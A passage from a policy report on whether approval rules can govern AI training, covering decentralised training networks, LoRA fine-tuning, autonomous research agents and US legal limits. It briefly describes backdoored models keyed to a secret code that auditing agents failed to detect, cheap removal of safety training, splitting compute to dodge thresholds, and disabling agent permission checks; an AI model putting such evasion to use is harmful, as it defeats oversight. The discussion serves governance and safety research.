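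Automation reduces the number of people who would know if an approval was false. If agents write the plan, prepare the data and run the training, the safety officer may be the only person who knows whether the approval was genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest that rules could require developers to train AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that behaviour or never add it, but they would then become possible witnesses.

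## What happens when training is spread across the internet?

Developers can now train one model on machines thousands of kilometres apart, and a few groups have done so over ordinary internet connections, with participants who join and leave at will. An approval rule could legally apply to such a run, but a regulator might struggle to find the run or anyone able to stop it. Inspectors can read a log, visit a building or interview a safety officer only if they know who is responsible for the run and where it takes place.

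### How sites train together over a slow link

In an ordinary large run, thousands of chips work in one building. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every step the groups average their results, so all the copies change in the same way. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update each other several times a second. Data-centre cables can carry that much traffic, but home connections are too slow. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

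Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way for sites to communicate much less often. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, takes its name from "distributed low-communication" and repeats a cycle:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy alone, on its own data, for perhaps 500 steps.
3. The sites exchange the total change in their weights since the cycle began.
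4. An "outer" update merges these changes into one new set of weights, and every site starts again from there.

In its simplest form, the outer update is an average:

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (w_start − w_i)

w_new = w_start − α × Δ

Here k is the number of sites, w_i is the value of a weight at site i when the sites exchange their changes, and α sets how much of the average change to apply. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and reaches 0.56 at one site and 0.52 at another. The average change is 0.04, so with α = 1 both sites start the next cycle at 0.54. Douillard and colleagues got better results from a version that also carries over some of the change from earlier cycles.

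In the main test, eight sites trained a model with 150 million weights. It predicted text slightly better than a model trained on the same amount of data by machines that synchronised after every step, even though the sites communicated 500 times less. When the sites exchanged changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, the error measure rose by only 2.9%. The largest model tested had 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

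### How much time does this save?

Suppose a model has 10 billion weights that take up 2 bytes each. A full set of changes is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, and takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, the machines work for 10 seconds and wait for 160, so they are idle about 94% of the time. Exchanging changes every 500 steps instead cuts the idle time to about 3%, because the machines work for 5,000 seconds between waits.

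This example leaves out the time a site needs to receive the merged result, which could double the wait. At 60 megabits per second, sending alone would take 44 minutes, and the machines would be idle about 35% of the time even with 500 steps between exchanges. But software can reduce the idle time by compressing the changes or sending them while training continues.

The example also ignores the quality of the result. Sites that train separately end up with different weights, and averaging those weights gives a slightly worse model than training together would. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight harms the model as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a single cluster to match its results. Epoch AI based its estimate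 on figures in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), which also found that the method works better as models get larger. Nobody has tested it on a frontier model spread over thousands of sites.

### One company or an open network

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that people in policy debates often confuse a company that uses several of its own data centres with a network that pools other people's machines and has no central coordinator. They use "decentralised" only for the network.

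Large companies spread their training mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI, which published it, expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

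Spreading a company's training run across several sites makes little difference to an approval rule. The company still has managers who can refuse a run, engineers who start it and records that cover every site. An inspector has more buildings to visit, and if some are abroad, the regulator needs help from another government.

An open network is harder to regulate because its machines have many owners, who may never have met. So far, these networks have produced much more modest results than the large companies have.

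| Model | Where it was trained | Weights | Training data (tokens) | Approximate computation (FLOP) | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet, by approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | Over the internet, by approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet, open to anyone with the hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
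| LLaMA-2-70B | In a conventional cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

The scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The computation is based on the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 112 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 14 sites. Nous Research followed with Consilience, which it describes in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as the largest distributed pre-training run up to that time. Consilience's score in the table comes from a checkpoint taken while the run was still in progress.

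Covenant-72B, from the company Covenant AI, appears to be the largest model trained over the internet with published results. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, but the system used contributions from at most 20 at a time, and 16.9 on average. They trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. This removes most of the doubt about whether training can work over slow connections, at least for about twenty well-equipped sites.

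Covenant-72B scores about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. According to Kryś and colleagues, start-ups in this field had hoped to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. Even a modest project can use more computation without an open network. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a three-month run that the research group Open Athena began in August. The run uses 11 rack-sized Nvidia systems and about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is nearly six times as much computation as Covenant-72B used.

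Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the biggest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B's computation falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs and is about 20 times below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pre-training does. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which a machine can do without calculating changes to the weights. Kryś and colleagues note that a model may run 1,000 times for every update, and that a participant sends back only the attempts and their scores. A single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run a model with 671 billion weights. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 using reinforcement learning spread across more than 800 machines, starting from an existing model with 32 billion weights.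 One set of tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from, though this may reflect a wider problem with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents a model with 36 billion weights, trained over the company's Psyche network, as evidence that the network is ready for production models.

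### Could anyone switch a network off?

Anyone with the right chips could join the Covenant-72B run, but people at Covenant AI still directed it. They chose the model's design and data, lengthened the schedule when fewer participants joined than planned, and reduced the training setting α from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled late in the run. An approval rule would cover these decisions. The participants also exchanged their updates through storage rented from one company, Cloudflare. A government with authority over both companies could have required Covenant AI to get approval and, if Covenant AI refused, ordered Cloudflare to block the storage. The team might then have moved to another provider, but the run would at least have been interrupted.

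Validator software, not people, picked the best updates for each round. It tested whether a participant's update reduced the model's errors and checked that the participant had trained on the assigned data.

Kryś and colleagues describe how a fully peer-to-peer network could run without a company in charge. The machines would check each other's work using cryptographic proofs, and a new machine could get its instructions from any of the others. If some dropped out, the rest would reorganise and carry on. No training network had reached that point by mid-2025, but several groups are working towards it. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* sets out a plan for Psyche to move from approved participants to full decentralisation. *Agora* (2026) describes training in which no central process holds the whole model or directs the run. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) presents a design in which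 participants train and use a model together without any of them ever assembling the complete weights.

Developers of these networks call the result the "no off-switch" problem. A regulator could still require approval from whoever publishes the code and starts the run. But if the model later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could obey an order to stop, because each participant could withdraw only their own machines. A court might also find no operator to hold liable.

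This problem gets worse as more people supply the machines. Covenant-72B had about 24 active participants at a time, each with expensive data-centre hardware, so officials could have ended the run by identifying the participants and getting most of them to leave. That would not work against 100,000 home computers in fifty countries. But home computers have far less memory and slower connections, and nobody has trained a large model on them.

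A company could also avoid seeking approval without using an open network, by renting machines from several cloud providers and splitting one run between them. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". Suppose a law requires approval above 10^25 FLOP, and a company without approval buys 3 × 10^24 from each of four providers. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 breaks the law, but each provider sees a customer well below the limit. Providers might notice that the four sites regularly exchange data, but only if they share information with each other. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates about every 38 minutes, and a company could vary the interval to hide the pattern. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

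### Why do compute thresholds erode?

An approval rule needs a compute threshold, since reviewers can't examine every small experiment. Barnett argues that a threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training lets a developer assemble a large run from clusters too small to be monitored. Algorithmic progress also threatens the threshold, because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

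Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model able to automate AI research takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, an equally able model would need only 10^25 FLOP after just over two years at the low rate, or after less than seven months at the high rate.

A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up. After three years at the low rate, a threshold of 10^25 operations would fall to about 4 × 10^23, slightly less than Covenant-72B used. At the high rate, it would fall to about 5 × 10^19, which a single H100 chip can perform in a day and a half, so student projects would need approval. The range is so wide that a legislator can't tell from it whether a threshold will last several years or a few months.

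Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which doesn't count towards a threshold on training. Barnett considers advances in distributed training difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible. Even if a government recalled chips, researchers would still know the better methods.

### What could governments do about it?

Barnett's plan would move all AI chips in clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Distributed training threatens this plan because it makes the remaining small clusters more useful. Barnett lists several possible responses.

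Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software stores several numbers for each one. A site with its own copy of a 72-billion-weight model therefore needs about 1.2 terabytes, so a limit of 500 gigabytes would have excluded the sites that trained Covenant-72B. But that limit would also cover the Apple desktop computer that Kryś and colleagues mention, and developers can avoid a memory limit by splitting the model between machines, as the start-up Pluralis Research has done with models of up to 8 billion weights.

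A lower size threshold for monitoring would be harder to evade. But it would also cover universities and small companies that have a few servers and no plans to build a frontier model, so inspectors would have many more sites to check.

Internet providers could look for traffic that suggests distributed training. They would have to monitor many innocent customers, and Barnett accepts that a competent adversary might evade detection. Covenant-72B's software compressed each update more than 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes per participant every 21 minutes, which wouldn't stand out in a data centre's ordinary traffic. Intelligence agencies could search for hidden runs directly, though a regulator may be unable to use secret evidence in court.

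Barnett also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent from cloud providers. This would keep the hardware in large, visible sites, but would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few big companies. Kryś and colleagues want cloud providers to check their customers' identities and monitor workloads, but found that work on both was progressing too slowly.

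The most drastic response would be to restrict research on distributed training itself. Officials would have to track researchers and interview them about their work, and the restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. Society would also lose some benefits of decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues point out that it could let people contribute private data, such as driving records, without handing it to an AI company. It could also keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies, which is a main reason people build these networks.

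### Does frontier training still need large sites?

Regulators can probably leave open networks alone for now. Frontier developers have little reason to train over the public internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can quickly adopt any technique that helps volunteers who train on open networks. A rule aimed at the biggest developers would therefore still apply to the most capable models, even if it missed every open network.

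Epoch AI expects this to remain true for the rest of the decade, although decentralised runs have been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs only fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five or six years, but they may run out of machines first. The largest precedent is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. AI training is a different kind of work, so a network of the same size would probably achieve less. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same sum spent on AI hardware could pay for a 2025 frontier run. But Bitcoin's participants earn money directly from their machines, and a training network would need to pay about as well.

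This case is about how far the networks are behind the frontier, but the danger depends on what their models can do. Suppose that a model at today's frontier could improve AI without supervision, and that open networks have a thousandth of the computation needed to train it. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the networks keep growing 20-fold, their effective computation would grow 60-fold each year, and they could train an equally capable model in less than two years. If the networks stop growing, they would need more than six years. Both figures assume that better algorithms work equally well over slow connections, which they may not. The model would be just as dangerous even though the frontier would have advanced by then.

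Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training limits the scale of models that regulation can affect if enforcement relies on large data centres. At present, such enforcement could miss training runs of around 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a network as powerful as Folding@home would raise that figure about fortyfold. But these figures are for training from scratch, and a group that starts from a released model can skip most of that computation.

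## Could the rule reach people who train openly released models?

Training a large model from scratch usually leaves evidence, such as a large building or a big cloud bill. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further may need only one computer and a few dollars. An approval rule could legally apply to that person, but a regulator would rarely find out about the training.

### What changes when a developer releases the weights?

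By the time a model is released, its developer has already paid for the most expensive part, which is the initial training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model.

A release also can't be undone, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government can recall copies from thousands of people. Barnett calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem, even for a model that has never left its developer, because normal training leaves copies on many machines.

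A company that keeps its weights private can still let customers train its model through an online service. It can check who those customers are, monitor what they train and cut off their access. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these controls, so the release is the last point at which refusing approval would affect every later user.

### How can one person retrain billions of weights?

The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary further training adjusts every number in every matrix, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA avoids most of that work:

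1. The software freezes all the original weights.
2. Next to each matrix W, it adds two thin matrices, A and B. Engineers call their narrow side, r, the rank. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.
3. The usual training cycle runs, but it changes only A and B.
4. The model then works as if each original matrix had become

W' = W + (α/r) × B × A

where α is a constant that scales the change. The user can save A and B as a separate file, called an adapter.

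Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B each have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights, so the software trains 65,536 weights, 1/256 of the number in W. A rank-1 adapter for the whole of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has about 3 million weights, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. At two bytes per weight, that adapter would take up about 6 megabytes, small enough to send by email.

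LoRA saves much more memory than computation. The model still processes every example with all its frozen weights, so LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds as much computation as full training.

Thinking Machines, which sells LoRA training, found that LoRA works as well as full training on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when there is more to learn than the adapter can hold. LoRA also matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1, because each attempt gives the model only about one bit of information, whether the answer was right or wrong. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplies about 320,000 bits, which an adapter with 3 million weights can easily hold.

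The company charges by the token, according to its current price list, *Models & Pricing*. The table shows what two hypothetical jobs would cost at those prices. The first trains a model on 10,000 written examples of 1,000 tokens each. The second is a reinforcement learning run with 320,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, and its cost excludes the small charge for reading the problems.

| Open model | Weights | 10,000 examples | 320,000 attempts |
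|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $4.40 | $333 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | $7.37 | $505 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | $320 | $18,240 |

A student could pay for most of these jobs, and a small company could pay for all of them.

### Who would approve AutoResearch's experiments?

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, a program much like the hobbyist's overnight run. The user gives a coding agent, such as Claude, a working setup for training a small language model on a single graphics processor. As Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch*, the agent then repeats a cycle:

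1. It edits the file that contains the model's design and training method.
2. It trains a model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text that was not in the training data.
4. It keeps the edit if the score has improved and discards it if not.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The human edits only a page of instructions for the agent, and Karpathy advises users to disable the agent's permission checks. In an announcement reproduced by Garry's List, Karpathy says the aim is to make the fastest research progress "indefinitely and without any of your own involvement".

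One early run of about 700 experiments found some 20 improvements that also worked on larger models, according to the blog post *The Loop Is Closing* (2026). Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Requiring approval for each training run would defeat the purpose of letting the agent run experiments unattended overnight. If a reviewer took five minutes per experiment, someone would have to work all night. Approving only the edits that the agent keeps would be manageable, since it kept about 20 from 700 experiments, and Karpathy restricted it to one file partly so that people could review its changes. But the reviewer would read those edits in the morning, after the training had taken place.

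The remaining option is to approve the whole programme of experiments once, before it starts. Approval by the user adds little, because the user wrote the instructions and wants the results. If an official must approve it, the number of applications becomes a problem. More than 42,000 people bookmarked the project within days. If a tenth of them started one programme a week and each application took ten minutes to review, the agency would need about 18 full-time reviewers for this project alone.

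All this effort would go into very small models. A night of AutoResearch on one H100 chip uses about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

### Whom could the law make responsible?

A law could place duties on the original developer, the person who modifies the model, the site that hosts it or the company that rents out the computers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares the first two in detail. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another organisation's model, including people who build new software around it without changing the weights.

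#### The original developer

A regulator can easily find the original developer, which usually has money and expert staff. Williams and colleagues suggest that the developer could test how dangerous a model might become after modification, vet customers, or block further training that uses more than 10% of the original computation. They concede that many of these measures would be impractical for open models. A developer can forbid dangerous modifications in its licence, but it would then have to find and sue strangers who ignored the terms.

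Built-in safeguards don't solve this either, because people can cheaply remove a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. One study found that even training on harmless data can accidentally weaken the safety training.

The developer can therefore meet its main duty only before release, by testing modified versions and withholding the weights if the results are bad. Barnett applies a strict standard, counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm or to help build a model that would. A government that adopted this standard could stop dangerous modifications, but it would do so by restricting open release, a much bigger step than requiring approval for autonomous training.

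#### The person who modifies the model

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that puts a model on the market is its "provider". Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

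Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than these limits allow. Covenant-72B, for example, was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. A modifier using LoRA, which needs about two-thirds as much computation per token, would have to train it on about 550 billion tokens to exceed the limit. The 10,000 examples in the price table contain 10 million tokens. Reaching one-third of 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 H100 chips about ten days and cost roughly $5 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify.

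A modifier who does qualify has duties only for the modification, and none of them requires approval before training. There may be fewer duties if the result is open-source, because Article 53 of the AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, if they publish the weights and details of the design. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

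The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Those requests went to providers, but very few people who fine-tune open models are providers.

The Commission also treats the original developer differently under the one-third test. It counts a model as the same model no matter how much more the developer trains it, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). If an approval rule for successor models used this definition, a developer could keep training one model for years and need approval only once.

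The test's main weakness is that computation is a poor measure of what a modification does. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve finished models, including fine-tuning and giving them tools. Most of the techniques improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Counting the original computation as well would not fix this, because every $320 job on a very large model would then exceed the threshold, even one that only taught the model a company's house style.

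Williams and colleagues therefore suggest a narrower test based on risk. A modifier would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly weakened its safeguards or had another reason to expect an unacceptable risk. This test is better targeted than the EU's, but it depends on people reporting themselves, and someone who removes safeguards to cause harm is unlikely to register. It would not cover AutoResearch as released, because the agent trains a new model instead of modifying a regulated one.

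#### Hosting sites

Most people get open models from a few sites, and Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 by early 2025. A law could require these sites to find out from uploaders who approved each model's training, and to remove a model if its uploader does not answer. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hosts to future research.

A host can slow the spread of a modified model, but it can't undo earlier downloads, and a person who trains a model for private use never uploads it. People could also download the original model from the host and share adapters privately, since an adapter may be only a few megabytes.

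Testing each upload would not reliably show what it had learned either. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trained models to favour a hidden topic when a prompt contained a secret code. An AI agent that could question both the original and the modified model 20 times was poor at finding the topic, and allowing 100 questions barely helped. The agent did well once it had the code.

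#### Cloud providers and suppliers of agents

Cloud providers have more control over the largest open models. Kimi-K3.1-Pro would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even if each weight were compressed to half a byte, while a good gaming graphics card has 24 gigabytes. Most people who want to train it will have to rent equipment, and a law could require the rental company to record a named person's approval. The company would have the customer's identity, the data and the bill, though it couldn't easily tell whether a person or an agent had sent the commands. An 8-billion-weight model fits on that gaming card at two bytes per weight, so the card's owner can train it without renting anything.

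AutoResearch shows that the company providing the agent may also be involved. If the agent is Claude, it runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, even though the training takes place on the user's own machine. Anthropic could search its records for such training loops and ask the user to confirm each programme. But the user could switch to an open-weight agent, and then no outside company would see any of the work.

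### Should small-scale training be exempt?

One argument for an exemption is that such training is limited in what it can produce. A five-minute experiment yields a tiny model, and LoRA falls behind full training when a model has a lot to learn. The most capable models still need a large and visible first run, which a rule could cover without affecting hobbyists. Even Barnett, who wants governments to be able to halt AI development, would permit some training with small amounts of computation or for narrow and safe purposes. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, though they note that harm is hard to trace to a modification.

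Supporters of open models also point to the cost for research. Thinking Machines, which has a commercial interest, wants to make fine-tuning "widely accessible and easily customizable". Much of the research that depends on cheap training is about safety and security:

- *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares ways of training a model to recognise unsafe prompts. All its computing on rented graphics cards cost $88.60.
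- *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) needed 108 adapters, at a total cost of about $1,012.
- The study of hidden topics used more than 40,000 adapters to develop a method that lets a modified model describe what it has learned. Each took between 0.2 and 2.4 cents' worth of computing to train.

One person spending five minutes on each approval would need about 20 months to review those 40,000 training runs, even though the computing cost less than $1,000. A regulator might want to use the method that the runs helped to develop.

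The harm to competition could be as serious. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation tends to burden small firms most, so start-ups might leave the market or never enter it. If the law made original developers liable for modifications, they might forbid modifications altogether. Hospitals and other specialised users would then depend on a few large companies that lack the knowledge to adapt a model to each field. A ban on open release would have the same effect, and in the United States it might also face a free-speech challenge.

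The main argument against an exemption is that it may not stay safe. The best open models are only some months behind the frontier, so an ability that justifies regulating a frontier lab today may be available to hobbyists within a year or so. The developer would already have trained that ability into the model, so hobbyists would not have to. LoRA makes this worse because it is efficient in reinforcement learning, so training an adapter with little compute may be enough to sharpen an ability the model already has.

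Many small experiments can also add up to a large research programme. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy wants AutoResearch to grow from one agent into a collaboration that can "emulate a research community". If 10,000 people each ran an agent for a night, the agents would run a million experiments, each far below a compute threshold. Anyone could then use the improvements to train a larger model.

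This argument is weaker for the large models than for open ones, because a frontier developer that used the volunteers' discoveries would still need approval for its own run, while open models can benefit from them without another large run. An exemption therefore makes sense as long as open models can't do much AI research by themselves. A legislature could write that condition into the law by requiring the regulator to test each major open release for this ability and reconsider the exemption if a model has it. The regulator could then tighten the rules for cloud providers and future releases, but copies of that model would already be on thousands of hard drives.

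## Which legal limits would a ban meet?

A regulator that finds an unapproved training run still needs a valid law to act on. In the United States, a developer could object that an approval rule restricts speech, that it is too vague to obey, or that a state had no power to pass it. If a network has no operator, there may be nobody to prosecute, and the regulator may be unable to enforce the law against a company abroad.

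### Is a training run speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to laws that make people get a licence before they speak. An approval rule is a kind of licensing law, so a court would have to decide whether training a model counts as speech.

The best-known cases on computer code come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required an export licence to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student, and Peter Junger, a law professor, sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, expresses ideas, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its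 rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The *Junger* court added that code also does things when a computer runs it, and that the government may regulate this function if the law passes an easier test, set out in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). The law must serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

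Under *Junger*, Karpathy could probably publish AutoResearch without anyone's permission, because it is source code that programmers read and discuss. Running it is harder to describe as speech, because nobody reads the arithmetic while 8,000 chips adjust a model's weights for three weeks. Cooking from a published recipe isn't speech for a similar reason. Releasing finished weights falls somewhere in between, because researchers share and study them but can't read billions of numbers the way programmers read code.

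A developer's best answer is that training is how it makes a model that produces speech. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. A developer also chooses which texts a model learns from and which answers the model should prefer, much as an editor chooses what goes into an anthology.

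This argument relies on people's choices about the model, so it is weakest for autonomous training, where software makes many of those choices. Those are the runs that most worry supporters of an approval rule. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, when she asked whether a company is still expressing itself if it lets an AI decide which posts to remove. A rule that only required a person to make the main decisions would therefore have a good chance of passing the *O'Brien* test.

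A rule that let officials refuse a training run because of the opinions the model might express would probably fail in court. Even a neutral rule would be more likely to survive a challenge if it included the protections that the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), including a short deadline for a decision and quick court review. These protections would also prevent an agency from blocking a run by never answering the application.

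### How precise must a criminal ban be?

The Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what is illegal, or that officials can enforce them as they like. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped on the street to show "credible and reliable" identification, because it let each officer decide what was good enough.

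The Sanders–Casar ban is the most exposed of the 2026 bills to a vagueness challenge, because it carries prison terms of up to 20 years and relies on an uncertain comparison with human ability. It also covers a model that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. A developer would have to predict how others might modify its model, and a jury might have to decide whether a modification that nobody has made would have been easy. The Supreme Court objected to a similar exercise in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which concerned longer sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved a serious potential risk of injury. Judges had to estimate the risk in an imaginary typical case of the crime, regardless of what the defendant had actually done.

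Supporters can reply that courts tolerate more uncertainty in rules for businesses. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that vagueness matters less when the penalties are civil, when the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing, or when a company can ask an agency what the rule means. Khanna's bill would create an agency that companies could ask, and its penalty for deploying an unauthorised system applies only to people who do so knowingly. A company can check whether it holds an authorisation, but it would still need to know which projects count as self-improvement and so require one.

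Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by setting a compute threshold. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Engineers can add up those operations before they start a run, so they don't have to guess whether the definition applies. But any compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can train equally capable models with fewer operations.

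### Could California act without Congress?

Congress can regulate AI companies through its power over trade between states. It has not passed an approval rule, so California may pass one first. But a federal law can override state laws (pre-emption), and the US House of Representatives draft would do so for three years.

During that time, no state could make or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes setting goals for training, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud, and regulate what happens once a developer deploys a model. The table shows how this might affect California's AB 1 and SB 27, as Newsweek describes them.

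| State measure | Would the draft block it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A moratorium on self-improving AI (SB 11) | Almost certainly | It regulates development directly |
| An emergency order to suspend a model's training (AB 1) | Almost certainly | Training is part of development |
| An emergency order to suspend a model's release (AB 1) | Probably not | States keep their power over deployment |
| A cap on computing power for frontier research (SB 27) | Probably | It limits how much a developer can train |
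| A limit on using a model to automate research inside the company (SB 27) | Unclear | Internal use may or may not count as deployment |
| A negligence lawsuit after an accident | No | The draft preserves such claims |

The draft is unclear about the case that matters most for an approval rule, in which a developer's own research agents use a model to build a successor. Under the draft's general definition, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party. But the section on state laws has its own definition, which only requires making the model "available for use". California could argue that a developer deploys a model as soon as its own research agents start using it. The developer would reply that those agents are building a successor, which nobody has deployed yet.

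A similar question would arise every five hours, when Cursor retrains Composer. Cursor has already deployed the model, but the draft treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result, so each retraining might count as new development.

In return for giving up their own rules, states would get a federal system of audits. Licensed private organisations would check large developers' safety practices, and a developer that broke the audit rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The audit system would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

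By early December, nobody had formally introduced the full draft. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that a separate House bill, introduced in July, takes up the draft's audits and transparency reports. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible.

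The White House would have more trouble overriding the states by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports on a group that has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025. The group's position has a sound basis, because an executive order instructs federal officials, and an agency can override state law only with powers Congress has given it.

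California would also face a limit on regulating activity elsewhere. Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate trade that a state may not favour its own businesses or directly control dealings wholly in another state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were outside California. By analogy, California could probably forbid the sale of models trained without approval.

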